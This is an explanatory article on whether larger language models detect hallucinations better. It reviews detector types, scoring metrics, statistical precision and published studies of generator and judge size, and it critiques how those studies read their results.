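# Does a larger model detect hallucinations better? The evidence for a plateau across model families

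## What hallucination detection is and whose size is being varied

Hallucination detection is the task of finding statements in a language model's output that are false or that the source document does not support. A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, and the resulting text can read smoothly even when it is wrong. When a model is used to summarise records or answer questions from documents, having people check everything it writes is too slow and expensive, so the checker is usually another program, very often a second language model.

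A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers set during training, and ranges from under one billion to many hundreds of billions. Larger models generally write better, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether they also detect hallucinations better. Much of the conflict arises because experimenters vary the size of different things and use different scores to measure detection.

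### Unfaithful and unfactual statements

Researchers classify hallucinations by what the text conflicts with. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source and factuality as agreement with real-world knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of unfaithfulness in which a summary says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, although the source article reports that the agency approved it in 2019. A chatbot that answers, without being given a source, that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes a factuality error.

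*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of detectors and their test sets, points out that faithfulness and factuality do not always coincide. If the article had misprinted the year as 2018, a summary that repeated 2018 would be faithful but false, and one that silently corrected it to 2019 would be true but unfaithful. Checking faithfulness means comparing two texts that are both provided, while checking factuality takes knowledge of the world, which a larger model has more room to store. Size might therefore matter more for factuality, though this is only a guess that needs testing.

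The boundary of faithfulness is a matter of convention. Gogoulou and colleagues count a sentence as hallucinated if the source does not entail it, meaning the source could be true while the sentence is false. Take the source "it is cold and wet". A paraphrase that reads "it is cold and windy" counts as a hallucination, and so does the negated version, "it is not cold and wet". The shorter "it is cold" does not count, because it only omits information. They loosened an older definition that required the sentence to contradict the source, under which "it is cold and windy" would not have counted as a hallucination.

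Test sets also differ in whether they label whole answers, single claims, or spans of words inside a sentence. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels mark characters, words, named entities or sentences. A score of 0.80 on one test set and 0.75 on another is therefore very weak evidence about which detector is better.

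### Four kinds of detector

The detectors that need the least compute compare the output with the source as text. Overlap metrics count shared words, so they can score a contradiction above a faithful output. In the weather example, "it is not cold and wet" contains all five words of the source, while the faithful "it is cold" contains only three. Entailment models do better. They are fairly small language models trained on pairs of sentences to predict whether one follows from the other.

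A judge is a language model that receives its instructions in a prompt: here is the source, here is the answer, does the answer contain a hallucination? The verdict can be a word, or it can be a graded score. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a widely used way to get the graded kind. Their prompt shows a question and a proposed answer and offers the options (A) True and (B) False. The experimenter then ignores what the model would write and reads off the probabilities it assigns to the two letters:

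$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

Other methods draw several answers to the same question and compare them. SelfCheckGPT, the best-known example, relies on the premise that well-grounded facts recur from sample to sample while invented ones vary (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026, *External Observers May See More Clearly*). If a model is asked five times for a minor poet's birth year, five different answers suggest that it is inventing them. Five identical answers are weaker evidence that the year is well grounded, because a model can repeat the same misconception every time. Belikova and Rykov therefore call consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support.

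A probe is a small classifier that detects hallucinations from a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a token. In a model of about seven billion parameters, a layer yields some 4,000 activations per token. The experimenter runs the model over answers already labelled as hallucinated or not, stores the activations $h$, and fits the probe to them. The probe is often plain logistic regression, which learns one weight per activation and turns the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability that the answer is hallucinated. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) uses probes of this kind on three models of about seven billion parameters, then extends the tests to models of up to 70 billion. These tests vary the size of the model, while the probe stays tiny.

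That model can be different from the one that wrote the text. An experimenter can run the text through any model with public weights and probe that model's activations as it processes the text. A model used this way is called a reader model. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) compared seven reader models, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and found that they detected hallucinations almost equally well.

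### Three sizes

So an experiment on "model size" may be varying the size of the generator (the model that wrote the text), of the judge, or of the model whose activations the probe uses. An invented example shows how badly these can mislead when someone mixes them up. Take one family of models with an 8-billion and a 70-billion version, let each write a thousand summaries, and let each judge all of them. Say the shares of correct verdicts come out like this:

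| | Summaries by the 8B model | Summaries by the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| **8B model as judge** | 80% | 70% |
| **70B model as judge** | 88% | 79% |

A researcher who keeps the 8B judge but switches to a larger generator sees accuracy fall from 80% to 70%, and may report that detection gets worse with scale. One who keeps the 8B summaries but switches to a larger judge sees accuracy rise from 80% to 88%. A researcher who has each model check its own work compares the table's diagonal entries, 80% and 79%, and reports that size makes no difference. All three measurements are correct, but the third is the least informative because the effects of a better judge and harder text cancel out. None of these results shows whether a probe would do worse on these summaries with a 1B reader model than with an 8B one, which would need a separate experiment.

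Published results give the invented numbers some support. Kadavath and colleagues had models of several sizes judge one another's answers and found that answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judge. So the generator's size has its own effect on detection. Gupta and Buscaldi trained classifiers on model activations to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. Activations from a model other than the generator could work as well as the generator's own, or better, even when that other model was smaller.

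Not every signal allows this swapping of models. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unfaithful answers, leaves out uncertainty scores on one of its test sets because a stand-in model's uncertainty poorly matches the original generator's. A model's uncertainty about its next token is specific to that model, but whether an answer agrees with its source depends on the two texts, so any competent reader model might detect it.

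### Scores, and what moves them

A detector can miss a hallucination or raise a false alarm, and the common scores weigh these two errors differently. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 10% of correct ones on two test sets of 1,000 answers each. The test sets differ only in their base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated.

| | Base rate 40% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
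| Hallucinated and flagged | 320 | 40 |
| Hallucinated and missed | 80 | 10 |
| Correct but flagged | 60 | 95 |
| Correct and left alone | 540 | 855 |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Specificity** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Precision** | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| **F1** | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags (320 of 400). Specificity is the share of correct answers that it does not flag (540 of 600). Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, 320 of 380 in the left column and 40 of 135 in the right. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is closer to the lower of the two.

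Nothing about the detector has changed between the columns. With sensitivity $s$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$, precision is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

and as $\pi$ shrinks, the false alarms from the mass of correct answers swamp the hits. Plain accuracy is no safer. At a base rate of 5%, a program that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

All of these scores depend on a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the detector raises a flag. Two other scores, AUROC and AUC-PR, cover every possible threshold instead. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain to radiologists that this area is the chance that a random diseased case gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one. The same definition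 applies to hallucinated and non-hallucinated cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show that a guessing detector's AUC-PR equals the base rate, so the score for guessing changes with the base rate of the test set.

As an example, a detector might give two hallucinated answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one, and the hallucinated answer has the higher score in four of them, so AUROC is 0.67. AUC-PR ranks the answers from most to least suspicious and averages the precision at each hallucinated answer. The precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so AUC-PR is 0.75. If each correct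 answer is replaced by ten copies of itself, AUROC stays at 0.67, but the precisions become 1/1 and 2/22, and AUC-PR drops to 0.55.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give the general form. Let $t$ run over the scores of the hallucinated examples, and let $F(t)$ be the false-alarm rate at threshold $t$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[F(t)], \qquad \text{AUC-PR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{\Pr(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

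and the base rate $\pi$ appears only on the right. The two papers disagree about which score to prefer when hallucinations are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour precision and recall, because precision tells a user how many flags to believe. McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUC-PR is better for rare events: what it really does is give more weight to mistakes among the highest scores, which may or may not be what the user cares about. For comparing sizes on one fixed test set, either score will do. Across test sets with different base rates, AUC-PR will mislead.

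AUROC and AUC-PR can rank the same results in opposite orders. One of Gupta and Buscaldi's classifiers had an AUROC of 0.90 at detecting the first token of a hallucination and 0.72 at detecting the tokens that continue one, but its AUC-PR was 0.33 for first tokens and 0.46 for continuing tokens. Guessing would give a much lower AUC-PR for first tokens, because they make up 2.4% of the text, compared with 27% for continuing tokens. The classifier's AUC-PR was therefore almost fourteen times what guessing would give for first tokens, and less than twice for continuing tokens.

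### How large a difference has to be

Many comparisons of size turn on gaps of one or two hundredths of AUROC, and a test set is only a sample. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, the typical distance between the AUROC on a sample and the AUROC on an unlimited supply of similar examples. With $\theta$ for the AUROC, $n_H$ hallucinated and $n_C$ correct examples,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_H-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_C-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_H\, n_C}}$$

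$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random hallucinated examples both outrank one random correct example, and $Q_2$ approximates the chance that one random hallucinated example outranks two random correct ones. In their worked example, an AUROC of 0.85 with 40 examples of each class has a standard error of 0.044, and halving that error would take four times as many examples.

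For the two test sets above, with an AUROC of 0.82, this gives a standard error of 0.014 at 400 hallucinated and 600 correct answers, and 0.037 at 50 and 950. Both sets contain 1,000 answers. So the base rate does not shift AUROC, but it does affect how precisely AUROC can be estimated, because the number of answers in the rarer class limits that precision.

When two detectors are tested on separate samples, the squared error of the difference between their scores is the sum of their squared errors. Hanley and McNeil calculate that telling 0.825 from 0.90 with 80% reliability takes 176 examples of each class per detector. By their formula, telling 0.82 from 0.84 takes about 2,700. Most studies of size need fewer because they run every detector on the same examples, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. Hanley and McNeil show in their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under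 receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), that this correlation reduces the error of the difference. With a correlation of 0.5, the error on the 400-and-600 test set falls from 0.020 to 0.014, which still leaves a gap of 0.02 well within chance.

### Two meanings of plateau

The word "plateau" covers two claims. The first is that accuracy stops rising beyond some model size within a single family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer released under one name. The second is that detectors of different sizes and from different families all have accuracies within a narrow range.

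To support the claim of a plateau within a model family, an experiment must test at least three sizes, since two show only a difference, and use the same method and examples for all of them. The gains must shrink towards zero while the scores are still well below 1.0. Comparing models within a family comes closest to changing size alone, because models from different families can also differ in architecture and training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers normally hold both constant when they study scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size.

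Showing that performance falls within a narrow band requires many families over a wide range of sizes, and a spread that is small compared with the effect of other changes, such as a better method. A narrow band doesn't rule out a trend with size within a family. The seven reader models tested by Singh and colleagues score within 0.023 AUROC of one another, but in two of the three families tested at two sizes, the larger model did slightly better.

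Either claim is that something is absent, which a weak experiment can easily seem to confirm. Hanley and McNeil warn that a small study with no significant difference may have missed one. One can reasonably conclude that there is no difference only if none appears in a sample large enough to reveal it.

### Why researchers expected size to help

The expectation has a history. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. With enough training data, loss fell smoothly as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

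$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and ten times the parameters multiplies it by 0.84. The improvement is dependable and slow. A more recent textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds a floor below which loss does not fall, and regards such laws as local fits to data. In any case loss is an average over all text, and no formula converts it into the share of hallucinations that a judge will catch.

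Kadavath and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2022. They had four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, answer trivia, arithmetic, programming and other questions, and then had each model give P(True) for its own answers. Self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases. Answers that a model rated above 0.5 were right more often than its answers overall, and this gap was wider for larger models. The researchers took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. But each model judged only its own answers, which corresponds to the diagonal of the invented table. On the programming questions, the smallest models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could score well as a judge by giving every program a low P(True).

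Newer models do not clearly repeat the pattern. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested five models, from one with 3 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on three sets of questions. Accuracy rose with size, but the AUROC of the models' confidence in their own answers did not, staying within what the paper describes as a narrow band.

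The differences between models are larger than "narrow" suggests. Taking the best of nine scoring methods for each model, GPT-4.1 beat the 3-billion-parameter model by 0.71 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but lost to it by 0.62 to 0.72 on the academic questions of MMLU. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the second gap is about five standard errors, far too large for chance alone. But the differences have no consistent direction. Since each of the five models comes from a different family, the experiment also cannot show whether self-evaluation would level off or keep improving with size within any one family.

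## Nine metrics applied to the output of 37 models

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies the size of the models that generate responses, but not the size of the detectors that check them for hallucination. Researchers who doubt that hallucination detection improves steadily with model size often cite the paper's conclusion that existing metrics "do not demonstrate steady improvements with increased model size". This can be mistaken for a finding about larger detectors, because a metric here is any program that scores a response for hallucination.

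### Two separate experiments

Kulkarni and colleagues first compared metrics with existing labels. Some of the labelled text came from BEGIN, a test set that Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021). It contains about 12,000 replies by four chatbots, each based on a given snippet of text. Three annotators marked each reply as supported by the snippet, unsupported, or generic ("I don't know about that"). Kulkarni and colleagues left out the generic replies. The rest of the text came from *HaluEval* (2023), which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT was asked to write, so its labels reflect how each answer was produced rather than an annotator's judgement.

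The second experiment used new text from 37 models in five families (OPT, Llama, OLMo, Phi and Gemma), ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Many came in two versions, one only pretrained and one instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions. The models answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and wrote replies for conversations from *FaithDial* (2022), where each reply should be based on a given snippet. Their text was generated with five decoding methods, which are ways of choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, beam search tracks several probable continuations at once, and the other three draw tokens at random in slightly different ways.

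Nobody labelled the new responses from the 37 models, and none of those models wrote the labelled text in BEGIN or HaluEval. The size experiment therefore cannot measure how accurately any metric or model detects hallucinations.

### What each metric computes

Four of the nine metrics measure similarity. ROUGE-L and SacreBLEU count the word sequences that a response shares with a reference answer. BertScore compares the two by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a paraphrase can still score well. Knowledge-BertScore (K-BertScore) uses the same method to compare the response with the source text.

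Two more metrics come from UniEval, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues presented in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022). They built one to judge the consistency of summaries and the other to judge the groundedness of dialogue. They trained the language model T5-large to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and computed the score from the probabilities of Yes and No, as in P(True). The training data had 30,000 examples per quality, half of them good texts and half texts they had damaged by rule, for instance by swapping names, changing numbers or substituting antonyms.

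*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) picks out the names and noun phrases in a response and uses a model to write a question that each one answers. A second model answers the same question from the source. For example, if the question is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?" and the response gives "LA" while the source gives "Los Angeles", an entailment model compares the two answers. Entailment scores 1, while a contradiction or a question the source cannot answer scores 0. Any other pair is scored by the words the two answers share. The response's score is the average over all questions.

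*FaithDial* trained the Critic, a classifier, on 14,000 hallucinated and 20,000 faithful replies. The last metric is a judge that Kulkarni and colleagues call GPT-4, although they used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Its prompt lists five ways the response can relate to the reference, and the researchers count two of them as hallucination: the response disagrees with the reference, or it is consistent with the reference but contains more. A true answer that goes beyond the reference can therefore count as a hallucination.

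### Agreement with the labels

Kulkarni and colleagues report weighted F1 for the Critic and the judge, which give yes-or-no verdicts. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for finding hallucinated responses and the F1 for finding correct ones, weighting each by the share of test responses of that type. They report AUC-PR for the other metrics because those give graded scores. The ensemble statistically combines five metrics.

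| | BEGIN: films | BEGIN: TopicalChat | BEGIN: Wikipedia | HaluEval: dialogue | HaluEval: questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 judge** (F1) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| **Critic** (F1) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| **Ensemble** (AUC-PR) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| **Q²** (AUC-PR) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
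| **K-BertScore** (AUC-PR) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| **UniEval consistency** (AUC-PR) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

According to the paper, a random guesser scores 0.50 on AUC-PR and 0.50 to 0.56 on weighted F1. The judge does clearly better than this everywhere, while UniEval consistency, which averages 0.50, is no better than guessing.

The 0.50 is right for HaluEval, where half the sampled answers are hallucinated. It is wrong for BEGIN. With a threshold applied, UniEval consistency flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 replies about films and was right 83% of the time, so about 83% of those replies must be hallucinated. The same reasoning gives 82% for TopicalChat and 61% for the Wikipedia conversations. Since a guessing detector's AUC-PR equals the base rate, K-BertScore's 0.70 on films is below guessing. (If the researchers instead treated faithful replies as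 the class to find, guessing would score 0.17, which is no closer to 0.50.)

Weighted F1 has a similar weakness. On TopicalChat, a program that flags every reply gets 0.74, which equals the Critic and beats the judge. The paper also reports how many replies each metric flagged and how often it was right, and from these one can work out approximate error rates:

| TopicalChat part of BEGIN | GPT-4 judge | Critic | Flagging everything |
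|---|---|---|---|
| **Replies flagged** | 52% | 97% | 100% |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| **Specificity** | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted F1** | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The judge misses more than a third of the hallucinations but rarely flags a faithful reply. The Critic has a higher F1 but can barely distinguish hallucinations from faithful replies here.

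The metrics correlate weakly with one another. On BEGIN, UniEval consistency has a moderate negative correlation with the judge, while K-BertScore and Q² have a mild positive one. UniEval consistency and K-BertScore share more than 80% of their correct verdicts on two parts of BEGIN, but only because both flag nearly everything.

### What changed as the generators grew

Kulkarni and colleagues then scored the new responses and plotted the scores against the size of the generator. They found no clear linear or monotonic pattern. ROUGE-L improved with size, while K-BertScore sometimes got worse. The Critic showed opposite trends on TruthfulQA and FaithDial. On TruthfulQA, K-BertScore showed the opposite trend from the Critic and the judge.

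They also sorted the models into bins by size and tested whether the scores differed between bins. For nearly all the metrics they used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all $N$ scores together and compares the mean rank $\bar R_j$ of each bin, containing $n_j$ scores, with the overall mean rank:

$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\sum_j n_j\left(\bar R_j - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

A large $H$ gives a small $p$, the chance of differences at least this big if size had no effect. These are the results, rounded to three decimals:

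| | TruthfulQA | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 judge** | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **SacreBLEU** | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Groundedness** | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| **Q²** | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| **ROUGE-L** | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| **BertScore** | 0.218 | 0.001 |
| **K-BertScore** | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| **Consistency** | 0.000 | 0.489 |
| **Critic** | 0.000 | 0.289 |

The paper's table contradicts its text, which reports that generator size has a consistently significant effect only on GPT-4's scores. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the effect is significant on both datasets for five of the nine metrics, and on one dataset for the other four. With a threshold of about 0.003 (0.05/18), which allows for the 18 tests, the effect is still significant on both datasets for SacreBLEU as well as GPT-4. These results are therefore poor support for the idea that generator size makes no difference to the scores.

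They are equally poor evidence that larger generators hallucinate less, because the test doesn't measure direction. Suppose 27 scores are split into three equal bins, from small models to large. $H$ is 23.1 whether the mean ranks are 5, 14 and 23, a perfect rise with size, or 23, 14 and 5, a perfect fall. Mean ranks of 14, 5 and 23, a dip followed by a rise, also give 23.1, since the formula squares each bin's difference from the overall mean rank. The paper takes GPT-4's rejections to mean that "its performance improves with size", but only the plots could show an improvement. Even then, the improvement would be in the generators' scores, since the judge was GPT-4o mini throughout.

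The bins also mix size with family. In the paper's box plots, they start at 0.5, 4, 20 and 70 billion parameters. Going by the paper's list of models, the third bin holds only OPT models and the fourth only Llama models. If the significance tests used the same bins, a difference between those two could come mostly from Llama's later design and training data rather than the step from 66 to 70 billion parameters. Instruction tuning was easier to test because most of the tuned models, though not the Phi ones, have an untuned counterpart of the same size and family. Instruction tuning had an effect in 16 of 18 tests, compared with 14 of 18 for size.

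Other experiments suggest that larger generators often hallucinate less, though the size of the difference depends on the measure. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger proprietary ones. The hallucination rate fell from 54.75% to 11.91% on a measure of whether a model recognises a given person or thing at all, but the rate of errors about precise details fell much less. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), larger models also hallucinated less on a set of 817 samples. But in *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), the share of hallucinated answers fluctuated as model size increased from 3.8 to 13 billion parameters within the Phi-3 family.

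### When a model declines to answer

The metrics disagreed most on the Gemma models. For Gemma 1 and 1.1, K-BertScore was low, which suggests a lot of hallucination, but the Critic and judge scores were good. Kulkarni and colleagues read the responses and found that these models tended to abstain. An answer like "I don't know" has little in common with the text it is compared to, so it scores low on a similarity metric. It also makes no claim that could be false, so it scores well with the Critic and the judge.

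Dziri and colleagues had already found that the median similarity score on BEGIN was lower for generic replies than for unsupported ones, although a user would usually prefer the generic reply. Q² can give generic replies a middling score. It discards questions whose subject is "I" or "you", and when no valid question remains, it compares the whole reply with the source and scores a neutral verdict as 0.5. The agreement table does not help choose between these treatments, because Kulkarni and colleagues had removed the generic replies from BEGIN.

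The effect of model size on hallucination rate can reverse depending on how abstentions are counted. Suppose a small model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 wrong, while a larger model answers all 100 and gets 40 wrong. The larger model has a higher hallucination rate per question (40% against 30%) but a lower rate per attempted answer (40% against 50%).

Something similar happened when human raters scored answers on TruthfulQA. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that always replies "No comment" is perfectly truthful. The largest models tested were generally the least truthful, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. But the larger models were also more informative. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said that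 a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck. These were early models, and the researchers chose over half the questions by discarding those the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the trend may not hold for current models, though the scoring rule still applies to anyone who uses the benchmark.

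### How a metric hides or invents an effect

Let $\pi$ be the true share of hallucinated responses from some generator, and let a metric have sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$. The share of responses it flags is

$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (s-f)\,\pi$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay fixed, a change in the true share changes the flagged share by $s-f$ times as much. At the error rates from TopicalChat, if a larger generator cut the true share from 60% to 40%, the judge's flagged share would drop from 41% to 30%. The Critic's would stay between 97% and 98%, so a researcher relying on it would report that size had no effect.

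The Critic can fail in the opposite way, by missing hallucinations, on FaithDial, the dataset its developers built it for. They trained a T5 model on FaithDial, and the Critic flagged 4.3% of its replies. Human annotators found hallucinations in 23.2% of a sample of 200 replies from the same model. The Critic therefore caught at most about a fifth of the hallucinations, and with sensitivity that low, it would register a true drop of 20 points as a drop of less than 4. The 37 models are different generators, so this may not be why the Critic's $p$ on FaithDial was 0.289, but it is enough reason not to treat that $p$ as evidence that size made no difference.

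A metric shows a spurious effect when $s$ or $f$ changes from one generator to the next. Dziri and colleagues found that similarity metrics and Q² gave higher average scores to unsupported replies that reused the source's wording than to supported replies that paraphrased it. If larger models paraphrase more, K-BertScore will fall with size even if faithfulness doesn't change. This might explain some of the decline that Kulkarni and colleagues saw, though they did not test this. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found in human studies that ROUGE has extremely low precision, so its small $p$-values for size don't show that it was tracking hallucinations.

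The study is therefore good evidence against comparing generators of different sizes with a single metric without first checking that metric on their output. To learn whether larger generators make hallucinations harder to detect, researchers would have to label responses from several model sizes within a family and calculate $s$ and $f$ for each size. They would need a different experiment to test whether a larger judge detects hallucinations better.

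## Prompted open-weight models as detectors

Testing whether a larger model detects hallucinations better requires giving different models the same texts. Gogoulou and colleagues did this with ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The larger model scored much higher in the Llama 3 family but lower in the Mixtral family. In both this test and a later one on real conversations, size helped in some families, but the choice of family, the training and the wording of the prompt could matter more.

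### Naming the hallucinated sentence

The texts come from HalluciGen, a test set that *Overview of the CLEF-2024 Eloquent Lab* (Dürlich, Gogoulou and colleagues, 2024) introduced for a competition. Each item has a source sentence and two "hypotheses", which are either paraphrases or translations of it. One is faithful and the other contains a hallucination, and the judge has to identify the hallucinated one. In one example, the source reports that the population has declined in about 210 of Sweden's 280 municipalities, and the hallucinated paraphrase states that it has risen in most of them.

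There are 119 paraphrase items in English, 119 in Swedish, and 100 translation items in each of four directions (English to French, English to German, and back). For the paraphrases, annotators checked model-written sentences and, when one was faithful, made a hallucinated partner by hand, for instance by changing a number or adding a negation. Most of the translation items come from an existing set of deliberately damaged translations. So the judges mainly had to spot planted errors, which Gogoulou and colleagues warn may not resemble the errors models make in practice.

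Every pair contains exactly one hallucination, so the judge needs no threshold and base rates don't affect its accuracy. A judge that picks at random is right half the time.

The researchers tried six prompts. In each, they told the judge to reply with only "hyp1" or "hyp2", and they cut the reply off after five tokens. A program then searched the reply for a label, accepting variants such as "2" or "first". If it found no label, or both labels, the reply was invalid and received no credit. In Prompt 5, they asked for the faithful hypothesis instead of the hallucinated one, so the program reversed the answer before scoring it.

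### Three families, three patterns

These are the F1 scores on the English paraphrases. The Llama and Mixtral models are instruction-tuned, unlike the two GPT-SW3 models, which come from a family built for the Scandinavian languages.

| Which hypothesis... | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-SW3 20B | GPT-SW3 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** is a hallucination? (term defined) | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
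| **2.** the same, after "You are an AI judge" | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| **3.** is a hallucination? (no definition) | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| **4.** logically contradicts the source? | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| **5.** supports the source? | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| **6.** is a bad paraphrase? | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
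| **Average** | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The Mixtral models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 8x7B model has about 47 billion parameters in total and the 8x22B model about 141 billion.

On average, Llama improves with size while Mixtral and GPT-SW3 get worse. In Swedish, GPT-SW3 improves too, from 0.31 to 0.44 with English prompts and from 0.35 to 0.45 with Swedish ones. But the effect of size depends heavily on the prompt. In English, all three families improve with size on Prompt 5, while on Prompt 4 one improves greatly and the other two get much worse.

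The Llama and Mixtral patterns hold across tasks. The two sets of paraphrases and four translation directions give 36 combinations of task and English-language prompt. The 70B Llama beats the 8B in 35 of them and ties in the other. The smaller Mixtral beats the larger in all except Prompt 5 on English paraphrases.

### How much could be chance

With about 100 items, single scores are imprecise. For a judge that is right on a share $p$ of $n$ items, the standard error is

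$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.04 for a score of 0.80 on 100 translation items, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. (F1 is not quite the share of correct answers, but here the two are usually close.) Averaging over six prompts doesn't help much, because every prompt uses the same items.

The average gaps in English, 0.35 for Llama and 0.18 for Mixtral, are each more than three standard errors, even before accounting for the judges having seen the same items. The gaps under a single prompt are harder to interpret. Mixtral's 0.03 under Prompt 5 amounts to about four items. Llama's 0.07 means that the 8B model got roughly 15 pairs wrong and the 70B model roughly 7. The paper reports only the totals, not how many errors the two models shared. If the 8B model also missed all 7 of the pairs the 70B model missed, the two differ on 8 pairs, all in favour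 of the larger model, and two equally good judges would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If they shared no errors, the split is 15 to 7, which would happen 13% of the time.

### GPT-SW3's fall comes from a fixed answer

GPT-SW3's apparent decline in English probably has nothing to do with its ability to detect hallucinations. Gogoulou and colleagues note that the 20B model answered "hyp1" for nearly every pair, so its score depends mostly on how often "hyp1" is correct. The published scores are consistent with weighted F1 and "hyp1" being correct for about 60% of the English items. Under those assumptions, always answering "hyp1" gives an F1 of 0.75 for the "hyp1" class and zero for the "hyp2" class, for a weighted score of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Always answering "hyp2" gives 0.23.

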